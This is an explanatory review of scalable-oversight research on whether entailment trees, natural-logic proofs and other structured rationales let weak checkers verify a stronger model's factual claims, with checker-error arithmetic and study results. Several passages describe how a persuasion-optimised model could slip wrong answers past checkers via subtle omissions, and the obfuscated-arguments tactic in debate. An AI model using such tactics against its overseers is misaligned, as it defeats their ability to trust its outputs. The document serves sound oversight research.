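# Can structured reasoning formats let weaker checkers verify a stronger model's factual claims?

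## Why ask a strong model to answer in checkable steps

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). The supervisor, which may be a person or a smaller model, is a weak overseer, or checker, because it must judge an answer it could not reliably have produced itself.

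People mostly ask a model factual questions they can't answer themselves, so they have no knowledge to check a wrong answer against. They can ask for reasons, but a capable model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer too. One proposed solution is to break the answer into parts, which a checker may be able to judge even without being able to judge the whole. Computer scientists have studied this idea since the 1980s, asking how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover and reach a reliable verdict. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, for splitting a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that people can supervise and recombine.

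For factual answers, the proposal is to make the strong model attach a rationale and write it in a structured format. A rationale is the reasoning or evidence a model shows in support of its answer, whether or not it reached the answer that way. A structured format is a rule about what the rationale must contain and how its parts connect, so that a checker can take each part separately. Researchers have worked mainly with four:

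- In an entailment tree, the model combines stated facts, a few at a time, into intermediate conclusions that lead to the answer.
- A natural-logic proof is a chain of small rewrites from a piece of evidence to the claim. Each rewrite carries a label for a logical relation, such as "equivalent" or "contradicts".
- Claim decomposition splits an answer into short statements, often called atomic claims, and the checker judges them one by one.
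- In a cited rationale, each step points to a source, sometimes with a word-for-word quote, and the checker can open the source and look.

Almost all the evidence on these formats comes from research experiments. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### A claim about Marie Curie

Suppose a model claims that Marie Curie won both her Nobel Prizes before the First World War. Laid out in parts, the argument runs:

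1. Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
2. Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.
3. She won no other Nobel Prize.
4. The First World War began in 1914.
5. Therefore Curie won both her Nobel Prizes before the First World War.

A checker who has never heard of Curie can see that line 5 follows, since 1903 and 1911 both come before 1914. But to confirm the dates themselves, the checker needs a record such as the Nobel Foundation's page *Marie Curie*, which gives 1903 and 1911.

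If we change 1911 to 1921 in the premises, it follows that Curie won one of her prizes after the war had begun. A model that concluded this would have compared every date correctly and made no error of reasoning, but its conclusion would be false.

An argument is valid, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Step validity likewise means that the conclusion of one step in a rationale follows from the premises given for it, whether or not they are true. Premise truth is whether the factual claims the rationale starts from are true, and no inference format can settle that by itself. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) similarly distinguishes validity from groundedness, which means that a step is faithful to the question or to the evidence supplied.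 Its example of an ungrounded step is the statement that Buddy Rich was born in Chicago when the retrieved document gives New York. Groundedness is a weaker requirement than premise truth, since a step can match a document that is wrong.

The two properties also need different tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing validity with explicit mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than judging how plausible a step looks. Code can confirm that 1911 is less than 1914, but it can't derive the year 1911 from the other premises, so someone has to look it up. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) give this as the likely reason that a method for exposing errors in mathematical explanations failed to carry over to factual ones. A checker can search calculations for inconsistencies, but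 a factual justification breaks into separate claims that each still need verifying.

If the model had written 1912 for the chemistry prize, a premise would be false but the conclusion would still be true. A checker who found the wrong date would have refuted the rationale without refuting the claim. A rule that rejects any answer with a bad step will therefore reject some right answers.

### Four premises and a condition

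The argument for structured formats needs four things to hold:

1. The parts together say what the whole says.
2. The checker can judge each part.
3. Correct verdicts on the parts settle the whole.
4. A model cannot easily get a wrong answer past the checks.

To be practical, the format must also not reduce accuracy much. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to write school mathematics solutions that a smaller model could check was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. They call this loss a legibility tax. There may also be a format tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it has to write in a set syntax such as JSON instead of free text.

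The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an early test of the whole argument with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotes, and a second expert added quotes meant to undermine it. Each judge saw a single step, without the rest of the tree or the full review, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged each step, and the whole claim failed if any step was weak.

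Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level trees, which averaged about four steps, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This is promising if the main goal is to keep out false claims. But the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and with 49 trees, a different choice changed the results considerably. When they required the 25th-percentile judgment on each step to exceed 50%, the procedure accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

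Ought's account of those nine is probably more useful than the totals. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film had political content and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim looked right, but together they did not support the full claim. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotes in reply, and a quote can't show that evidence is missing. The Curie argument has a similar weak spot at line 3. If that line were left out, every remaining line would still be true, but nothing would support the word "both".

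*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related worry that even if an oversight procedure requires each report to be accurate on its own, it may not control what else the exchange leads the overseer to believe.

Judging the steps was also hard. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they tended to believe claims, including most of the false ones. In eight of the nine cases where they accepted a false claim, the steps were complex, so the splitting had not gone far enough to make them easy to judge.

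The kind of claim determines whether verdicts on its parts settle the whole. For the Curie claim they do, by simple logic, and for some database queries one can prove a form of the premise. Ought's steps were only likely to hold, not certain. Four independent steps that are each 90% likely to hold will all hold only about 66% of the time, so a tree can pass at every step and still give its conclusion fairly weak support.

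There are theoretical reasons to worry that a wrong answer could get past the checks. The UK AI Security Institute describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when two AIs debate a question by breaking it into subquestions. A dishonest debater can, with little effort, force an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem.

### The arithmetic of many checks

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps. If these errors are independent and one rejected step is enough to reject the whole answer, the checker will reject about 40% of flawless ten-step rationales (1 − 0.95^10) and nearly two-thirds of flawless twenty-step ones.

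Now suppose one of the ten steps is bad and the checker catches bad steps 70% of the time. The rationale passes only if the checker misses that step and raises no false alarm on the nine good ones. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.95⁹, or about 19%, so the checker rejects the answer about 81% of the time. Only 70 of those 81 percentage points come from catching the error. The other 11 come from cases where the checker misses the bad step but objects to a good one.

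Most experiments would count it as a success when a judge rejects a wrong solution, even if the judge's reason is bad. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has largely asked whether judges reach the right verdict on a solution, and much less often whether they find its actual flaw. Their five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, include expert notes on the errors so that researchers can score verdicts and error-finding separately. A judge who rejects solutions for bad reasons has not shown much ability to find errors, so its results may not carry over to harder problems.

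If three people judge each step and the majority rules, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 0.7% and the catch rate rises from 70% to 78%. A flawless rationale then passes 93% of the time, and the checkers still reject the flawed one about 80% of the time, now almost always because they caught the actual flaw. This triples the labour, and the figures assume that the three checkers err independently. Ought's judges shared a tendency towards belief, which suggests that real people may not.

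*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) formalizes this kind of trade-off. In its model, a person questions an AI about a fixed claim and rejects the claim at the first failed check. Let *q* be the greatest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, *c* the least chance that the person executes the check correctly, and *a* the least chance that an honest model replies adequately. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and passes *n* checks with probability at most the product of *n* such terms. A true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least the product of the *n* values of *a* × *c*. Both products shrink as checks are added, so a review must be long enough to keep out false claims but short enough to let true ones through. In one example, *q* is 0.2, the model always replies adequately,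 and *c* starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. Reviews of 2 to 11 checks then keep false acceptances to at most 10% and false rejections to at most 20%.

Those numbers look much better than the ten-step ones because each of their checks has a known chance of exposing a false claim wherever the fault lies, while in a ten-step rationale with one bad step, only one check tests the faulty step. Their running example shows how much this matters. An organiser reviews a conference schedule by testing one randomly drawn requirement each round. If the schedule breaks one of a hundred requirements, each draw has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding the conflict. The organiser would need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of catching it, about three times the work of checking all hundred.

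Several small checks can be more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare checking a matrix product by full multiplication with checking it by five quick randomised tests. Full multiplication is exact, but in their model a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a false product in up to 6.2% of cases, over the 5% limit. The five tests lower that bound to 3.3% and still accept a true product at least 91% of the time. This result depends on how demanding each task is assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of full multiplication, it also meets their targets for rejecting false products and accepting true ones. They did not measure real people, so the model shows when splitting a check could help, but not how often it does.

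### Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected

A checking scheme is complete if it accepts right answers and sound if it rejects wrong ones, including those written to persuade. This use of "sound" can confuse readers who know the term from logic, where it describes a single argument that is valid and has true premises.

Kirchner and colleagues define completeness and soundness in strict and relaxed forms. Under the strict definitions, a scheme is complete if the helpful model always produces a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and sound if no model of the same family can get an incorrect solution accepted. Neither people nor neural networks will meet that standard, so in practice the researchers look for a high rate of correct, accepted solutions from the helpful model and a low rate of false acceptances when another model makes a limited effort to fool the verifier.

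Soundness therefore concerns the worst case, which the 81% average above doesn't measure. Suppose the checker catches 70% of bad steps overall but only 20% of a certain kind, perhaps subtle omissions. A model optimizing for persuasion would make that kind of error. The checker would then reject only about 50% of flawed rationales, compared with the 40% of flawless ones it already rejects.

Research on how people use AI advice describes similar errors from the user's side. Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading people this way because the grade is only available afterwards and can depend on luck. Two identical loan applicants may get the same AI forecast, and one repays while the other defaults. They prefer to ask whether people deferred to the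 AI when it was likely to do better than they would. Luck matters less for a settled fact like the year of a prize, but another of their examples applies to facts too, and it shows that relying on a model well doesn't guarantee accurate final answers. Two people who can tell perfectly when an AI is right both show near-perfect reliance, but if the AI is right only 10% of the time and they must otherwise rely on their own skill, one may finish with 82% of answers correct and the other with 55%.

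A single accuracy figure hides all this, particularly when the model is usually right. Zhu and colleagues note that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90% without reading any of them, so their verifiability score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The ten-step checker illustrates the same problem from the other direction. The figures below assume that 90% of answers are right, that right answers have flawless rationales, and that wrong answers have exactly one bad step.

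| Checking rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| One checker per step | 60% | 81% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Majority of three per step | 93% | 80% | 92% | 2.4% |

Overall accuracy is far lower with the lone checker than with no checking. The checker rejects many good answers, but it cuts the share of errors among the answers it accepts by about two-thirds. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and what happens to the rejected answers.

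### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Much work on explainable AI has instead tried to show how a model reached its output, which they argue hardly matters for a single decision. In their view, a justification that the model generated afterwards but the reader can check is more useful than a faithful account of the model's weights that the reader can't check.

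Fok and Weld's clearest illustration is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a route to the exit, the person can trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in moments. Tracing can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because a drawn route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that no other route works. How much the drawing helps also depends on the question. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to one of them would barely help, and that the person would need the shortest route to each.

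Highlighted words in a text can also be enough to verify some answers but not others. One highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review does not show that the review is favourable, because the verdict may come in the last line.

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experiments and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the team did not do better. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team did better. In the other three, the team did better without verification, but it had also done so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, and the 21 failures and five successes differ in other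 ways. Most of the failures involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, where the AI listed the factors that had weighed most. The five successes were a maze task and four kinds of question answering. Two studies in the table are more closely comparable because both used multiple-choice questions on long texts. In one, a fixed written rationale did not make the team better than either alone, while in the other, people who could question the model about its reasoning did better than they or the model did alone.

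## Entailment trees

Most research on entailment trees builds on EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). It contains 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. A tree's leaves are the facts it starts from. Each step draws one conclusion, which later steps can use as a premise. The last step reaches the root, a sentence that combines the question and its answer.

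One tree that their model wrote explains why cheese won't melt in the fridge. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Things put somewhere cold stay cold, and a refrigerator cools things. So things put in a refrigerator stay cold.
2. The cheese is in the refrigerator. So the cheese stays cold.
3. Cold things don't melt in the cold. So the cheese won't melt in the refrigerator.

This tree has four leaves, two intermediate conclusions and a root. A checker can judge step 2 without looking at step 3. Step 1 isn't logically valid, because the leaves don't include the premise that the inside of a refrigerator is a cold place, but few readers would object. EntailmentBank requires only that each conclusion be one that "a person would typically infer", a looser standard than validity.

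Three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, wrote the EntailmentBank trees. They picked leaves from a collection of science facts, added their own facts where needed, and wrote the intermediate conclusions. Their informal goal was to include everything a young child would need to know. A different author then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole set took about 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps.

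### How often models got whole trees right

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks in which the model receives the correct answer and has to write a tree that ends with that answer. In the easiest, it also receives exactly the leaves it needs. In the second, it receives those leaves mixed with 15 to 20 irrelevant facts. In the hardest, it must find the leaves in a collection of about 11,000 facts.

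Software then compares the model's tree with the human one. It checks whether the model chose the same leaves, whether each step combines the same sentences, and whether each intermediate conclusion is close enough in meaning to the human version. A tree counts as fully correct only if it passes all three checks.

The model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, got 35.3% of trees fully correct on the easiest task, 25.6% on the second and 2.9% on the hardest. On the second task, it got 79% of the one-step trees right, 18% of the two-step trees, and only 3 of the 169 trees with three or more steps.

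These figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues had raised the score on the hardest task to 11.5% with a smaller model that searched for new facts after each step (*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*). There appear to be no published scores on the three original tasks for models from 2025 or 2026.

The automatic scoring was also too harsh. If the human tree combines three facts in one step, and the model combines two of them first and then adds the third, both trees may be valid, but the model gets no credit for its steps. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest task themselves and judged 58% fully correct, compared with 35.6% under automatic scoring (later revised to the 35.3% above). With a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the gap is probably real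 but its size is uncertain.

### Steps that do not follow

In about a fifth of the imperfect trees that Dalvi and colleagues examined, the model had chosen the right leaves but combined them badly. One question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the correct answer was no. The model took the facts that one person is in a dark room and another is looking into it, and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. This doesn't follow, because someone can look into a room without seeing anything, and it contradicts the answer the tree was supposed to explain. The tree would still have received full marks if only its leaves were scored.

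Almost anyone can catch this mistake, because everyone knows that people need light to see. But a reader who knew nothing about telescopes might well accept a step concluding that a telescope could detect a star because someone had pointed it at the star.

In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sort bad steps into three kinds:

- An unsupported conclusion conflicts with the premises, is irrelevant to them or does not follow from them. The dark-room step is an example.
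- A repeated premise is a conclusion that only restates something the step started from.
- A step has a missing premise if it relies on knowledge that its premises don't state, and adding one more of the supplied facts would make it correct.

The model that Dalvi and colleagues trained wrote a whole tree at once with all the facts in its input, so it could use a fact in a step without listing it as a premise. METGEN builds the tree one step at a time. Each step goes to a module trained for one type of inference, such as applying an if-then rule, and the module receives only that step's premises. In a sample of 100 steps, this cut the share with missing premises from 17% to 2% and raised the share of valid steps from 38% to 70%.

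The raters were three students whom the researchers invited "as experts". They agreed closely with each other, but their verdicts were the standard of correctness, so the study can't show how often they were mistaken. They also judged 39% of METGEN's whole trees valid on the task with irrelevant facts. This is close to the 34% expected for a tree with three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of being valid.

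### The missing premise

A missing premise is probably the hardest flaw for a non-expert to see. Readers can spot a repeated premise by comparing two sentences, and an unsupported conclusion often conflicts with something in the text. But when a premise is missing, every sentence in the text may be true, and the reader has to work out which premise was left out.

Readers who know the subject often fill a gap in a tree without noticing. In a tree about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, Dalvi and colleagues' model left out the fact that mosquitoes feed on animal blood. Most adults would supply it automatically, and the conclusion happens to be true. But readers who don't know the subject may assume that some fact fills the gap when none does.

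Weir, Sanders and colleagues give an example of premises that don't support their conclusion in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024). A question asks which acclaimed director made several mob films featuring Frank Vincent, an actor who also appeared in the 2005 film *Remedy*. The intended answer is Martin Scorsese, but a language model argued for Ralph De Vito. Its premises were that Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob films, and that De Vito directed several mob films. Even if all three are true, they don't show that Vincent was in De Vito's films. A film enthusiast would object at once, but someone who has never heard of De Vito may see "mob films" in two premises and assume they are the same films. Ought's judges made the same kind of mistake with film reviews.

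People also leave premises out of their own arguments. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined 386 human-written derivations for logic problems, in which each step cited its premises. They translated the conclusions into formal logic and had a solver check whether each followed from the cited premises. Only 52.3% of the derivations passed in full. Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 did follow once the solver could use all the premises of the problem, so in most failed steps the writer had cited too few premises or the wrong ones.

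The solver could tell incomplete citations from bad reasoning because each logic problem comes with a fixed list of premises. Factual questions have no such list, so a checker who finds a gap must still check whether any fact fills it.

### Trees for wrong answers

Every tree in EntailmentBank explains a correct answer, so the dataset can't show whether a model could write a convincing tree for a wrong one. While building the system described in *Entailer* (2022), Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark ran an early version on the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, and it produced a proof of some kind for each. In one of their examples, a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The step is valid, but the second premise is false.

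The finished system, Entailer, tries to filter out such proofs. For each candidate answer, it generates premises that would support it. It then asks the same model whether each premise is true and whether the step from premises to answer is valid, and multiplies the resulting confidence scores. If a proof of a premise scores higher than the model's direct confidence in that premise, Entailer adds the proof to the tree as another layer. It picks the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

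This reduces accuracy only a little, if at all. Entailer's best version scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the same as when the model answered directly. But it took about six minutes per question.

The filter checks premises only against the model's own beliefs, so a false belief can pass. One proof used the false premise that a shortage of water forces desert plants to grow closer together, and concluded that they do. Other proofs failed because a general rule had exceptions. In one, the premises were that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit, and the conclusion was that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. The premises and the inference all sound right, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the model got right when answering directly. They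 attributed a third of these errors to false beliefs, nearly half to bad reasoning and the rest to faulty questions.

Six people from the Allen Institute for AI, where Entailer was developed, judged one-step proofs for 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. They said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of the explanations from an earlier system. All 100 answers were correct, so the study didn't test whether people would reject a wrong one.

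At another stage of the project, crowdworkers did see proofs of wrong answers, labelling each premise and the step itself as true, false or unclear in 3,673 of the early version's one-step proofs. Because the conclusions were false, each proof had to contain a flaw. The exercise could have been a good test of lay checkers, but Tafjord and colleagues used the majority votes to train Entailer.

Weir and colleagues later measured how well annotators had agreed about the steps in Entailer's proofs. Raw agreement was 70%, but Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The majority label was that the step held, but Weir and colleagues found that many steps contained redundant, irrelevant or fallacious arguments. They blame the instructions, which asked little more than whether the reasoning went wrong. This suggests that untrained people judge single steps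 leniently and inconsistently, even in elementary science.

### What people needed to repair a tree

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that lets people correct Entailer's trees. In one exchange, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then responds that magnets attract copper, and after the user rejects that too, it reaches the right answer. TeachMe stores the corrections and retrieves them for later questions.

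Eight in-house users each corrected trees for five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. The system's score on 26 related questions the users had not seen rose from 38% to 55%.

The users already knew the right answers, so the experiment shows that people can repair a tree they know is wrong, but it doesn't show whether they can identify the wrong trees themselves. The users' most common action, at 37%, was to give the system a new fact to use. "Fact is missing" made up another 24%, "fact is false" 12%, and "bad reasoning" 5%. A weak overseer would often lack the facts that these users supplied.

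### Stricter judging of steps

If people disagree about steps because the question is vague, a detailed rubric might help. Weir and colleagues wrote one with more than 30 conditions. Raters score each premise for relevance and redundancy, and in some cases for truth, and then score whether the premises together are enough. Four of the researchers applied the rubric to about 1,000 steps proposed by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Before discussing their disagreements, they reached 79% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.53, which is clearly better than earlier datasets but far from perfect for experts using their own rules. They attributed most disagreements to human error, such as failing to notice a flaw.

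Only 27% of the steps passed. These were raw proposals, some of them for wrong answers, so a finished tree should do better.

On the science questions, raters also judged whether the premises were true, and no step supporting a wrong answer passed. On the trivia questions, they didn't judge truth, because few people know facts such as an actor's year of birth, and some steps supporting wrong answers passed. The rubric therefore excluded wrong answers only where raters could also check the facts. The science questions came from school exams, so the raters could probably have answered many of them without a tree.

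Models did less well as judges. GPT-4 with the rubric accepted 90% of the good science steps, but only 55% of the steps it accepted were good. A much smaller model trained on GPT-4's judgments accepted only 57% of the good steps, but 68% of the steps it accepted were good. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better.

A system can address premise truth by accepting only leaves that come from a trusted source. *NELLIE* (2022) searches for trees whose leaves rest on text that people have provided. Its successor, TREEWISE, can search Wikipedia and uses judges trained with the new rubric to discard bad steps. These judges raised its accuracy on EntailmentBank's questions from 72.8% to 79.2% when it drew on a clean set of science facts. GPT-4, not people, scored the quality of its trees.

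In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) let TREEWISE draw on facts written by GPT-4 as well as Wikipedia. The share of correct science answers for which it found a complete tree rose from 84% to 92%. But three-quarters of the knowledge in those trees then came from GPT-4's facts, so a reader could no longer assume that the leaves of a complete tree had a human source. In a separate test on medical questions, two senior medical students rated how useful individual facts were for exam study, but they did not judge any trees.

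### Later work and the missing human test

Recent follow-up work has mostly used entailment trees to train or test models. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits EntailmentBank's trees into single steps and uses them to train models to translate text into logic. In *ARCHE* (2025), models build reasoning trees from the introductions of scientific papers, and an automated check returns faulty draft trees for correction.

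No published study appears to have measured how accurately people outside the research team judge complete entailment trees for a mix of right and wrong answers. The ratings described above came from authors, colleagues, invited students or crowdworkers producing training data.

The nearest test is *Graphionale*, in which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4's reasoning to 204 online participants, either as text or as an argument map. Like an entailment tree, the map links premises to intermediate conclusions and a final answer, but it can also include objections. The AI's answer was wrong in 5 of the 15 trials. On verbal reasoning questions, people who saw the map were better at trusting the AI when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong. The benefit was larger on hard questions and among more analytical people. On visual puzzles, the map made people worse at this. For both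 types of question, people preferred the format that helped them less.

Wang and colleagues generated the text and the map from the same argument. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of drawing the argument's structure, but not whether a structured argument is easier to check than an ordinary explanation.

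## Natural-logic proofs and steps checked by a solver

A person or a model has to judge whether each step in an entailment tree follows. With natural-logic proofs and solver-checked steps, a deterministic procedure does part of this checking.

Natural logic compares sentences phrase by phrase, without translating them into formulas. Logicians developed the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 2007 Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning used it in NatLog, a program for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos applied it to fact-checking in *ProoFVer* (2021).

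### From phrases to a verdict

ProoFVer starts with a claim and some sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. A language model splits the claim into phrases, pairs each with a phrase from the evidence, and labels the pair with a relation. Each relation is between the sets of things the two phrases are true of. In the table, E is the set for the evidence phrase and C is the set for the claim phrase.

| Relation | Definition | Evidence phrase / claim phrase | Effect on a verdict of "supported" |
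|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | E and C are the same set | "was awarded" / "won" | None |
| Forward entailment | E lies inside C | "in Ulm" / "in Germany" | None |
| Reverse entailment | C lies inside E | "in Germany" / "in Ulm" | Not enough information |
| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover everything | "is not a short story" / "is a short story" | Refuted |
| Alternation | No overlap, but some things are in neither | "is a novel" / "is a short story" | Refuted |
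| Cover | They overlap, and together they cover everything | "fiction" / "not a novel" | Rare, so ProoFVer treats it as independence |
| Independence | Anything else | "attracting" / "feeds" | Not enough information |

A fixed rule, which Gabor Angeli and Manning designed in 2014, updates a verdict label by label, from left to right. The verdict starts at "supported", changes as the last column shows, and stays at "not enough information" once it gets there. If the verdict is "refuted", a second negation changes it back to "supported", while a second alternation or a forward entailment changes it to "not enough information".

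Suppose the evidence is "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" and the claim is "Einstein was born in Germany". The proof has three steps:

1. "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" are equivalent, so the verdict stays at "supported".
2. "Was born" is the same in both, so the verdict stays at "supported".
3. Being born in Ulm is a way of being born in Germany. This is forward entailment, and the final verdict is "supported".

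If we change "Germany" to "Austria", step 3 becomes an alternation, because nobody is born in both places, and the verdict becomes "refuted". If we change "Germany" to "March" instead, the evidence phrase is unrelated to the claim phrase, and the verdict becomes "not enough information".

ProoFVer can only copy phrases from the claim and the evidence, and it has to work through the whole claim in order, so it can't invent a quotation or skip part of the claim. Krishna and colleagues describe the proofs as faithful explanations by construction because the verdict depends only on the labels.

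The format does not seem to have reduced accuracy. ProoFVer got 79.5% of verdicts right on FEVER, a large set of claims that people wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, which was the highest accuracy on the public leaderboard at the time. An ordinary classifier using the same retrieved sentences scored 79.2%.

### What people could predict from a proof

Krishna and colleagues then tested whether the proofs helped people predict ProoFVer's verdicts. Their 15 participants were doctoral students, postdocs and industry researchers, mostly in computing or computational linguistics. For some claims, participants saw the proof and the evidence sentences it used, with plain phrases such as "incomplete evidence" in place of the relations' names. For others, they saw only the claim and all five retrieved sentences. They weren't told the rule that turns labels into a verdict. The test covered 60 claims,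 and three people judged each version of each claim.

Participants predicted the verdict correctly 81.7% of the time with a proof and 69.4% without one. The proofs barely helped when the verdict was "not enough information" (66.7% against 65%), often because participants supplied the missing information from their own knowledge. Some of the overall benefit may also have come from reading fewer sentences, since the proof version left out the ones ProoFVer hadn't used.

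*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) chooses each relation by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other. Trained on 32 annotated claims instead of more than 140,000, it reached 70.3% on FEVER, compared with 78.5% for the fully trained ProoFVer. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later system that needs no annotated proofs.

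Six graduate students in computer science or linguistics, none of whom knew natural logic, evaluated proofs from QA-NatVer and ProoFVer for the same 20 claims. They saw only the proof, again with plain-language labels. They predicted the system's verdict and rated the proof's plausibility out of five. They predicted the verdict correctly 90% of the time with QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% of the time with ProoFVer's. They rated QA-NatVer's proofs 4.61 on average and ProoFVer's 4.16.

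Both studies counted a response as correct if it matched the system's verdict, even when that verdict was wrong. Someone could therefore score 100% and still believe every false verdict. The fixed rule already does this prediction task perfectly, so a weak overseer would be more useful for judging whether the labels are right. Neither study tested whether people would reject a proof with a wrong verdict.

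### Well-formed proofs with wrong steps

Aly and colleagues asked three people from outside the research team to judge whether the labels were correct. Across the proofs for the same 20 claims, the judges found 87.8% of QA-NatVer's labels correct, but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's. The students had rated those ProoFVer proofs 4.16 out of five for plausibility, so a high plausibility rating is poor evidence that the steps are right.

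ProoFVer made mistakes even when it paired a phrase with an identical one. The relation should then always be equivalence, but in the 9,832 such cases that Aly and colleagues examined, ProoFVer chose another relation 16.3% of the time, usually independence. In one proof, it failed to match "Highway" with "Highway" but still reached the right verdict.

The likely cause is how Krishna and colleagues trained ProoFVer. They generated its training proofs automatically and discarded those that led to the wrong verdict. A proof with a wrong label could survive this filter if its verdict was right, and Aly and colleagues suspect that this taught ProoFVer shortcuts to the verdict. For example, one independence label anywhere in a proof is enough to produce "not enough information", so a model that has guessed this verdict can attach the label to almost any pair of phrases. The verdict still follows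 from the labels, as Krishna and colleagues promised, but the labels may not describe how the phrases are related.

### What natural logic handles badly

A proof can also go wrong when every label is right. One false claim said that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", while the evidence called it a comedy drama. ProoFVer labelled "neither a drama" as negated by "drama" and "nor comedy" as negated by "comedy". Both labels are reasonable, but the two negations cancel out, so the verdict was "supported". A checker who approved each step would have approved a false claim. This breaks the condition that correct verdicts on the parts must determine the correct verdict on the whole claim.

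In another case, the claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh, but according to the evidence it was a single by DJ Fresh. ProoFVer classified the claim as "supported" and gave the same labels when "mistakenly" was removed. Requiring a proof to cover the whole claim doesn't ensure that every word affects the result.

Natural-logic proofs can fail on claims involving numbers because their relations don't include arithmetic. In one claim, North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940, but the evidence gave the dates as 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared the start years and the end years separately and found two alternations, so it returned "not enough information" even though the evidence plainly refutes the claim.

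ProoFVer is also less accurate on claims that need more than one sentence of evidence. It got 67.5% of those verdicts right, compared with 81.6% on the rest. It can move from one sentence to another through a linked name, but it gives each phrase a single relation, so the proof can't include a chain of facts about one phrase.

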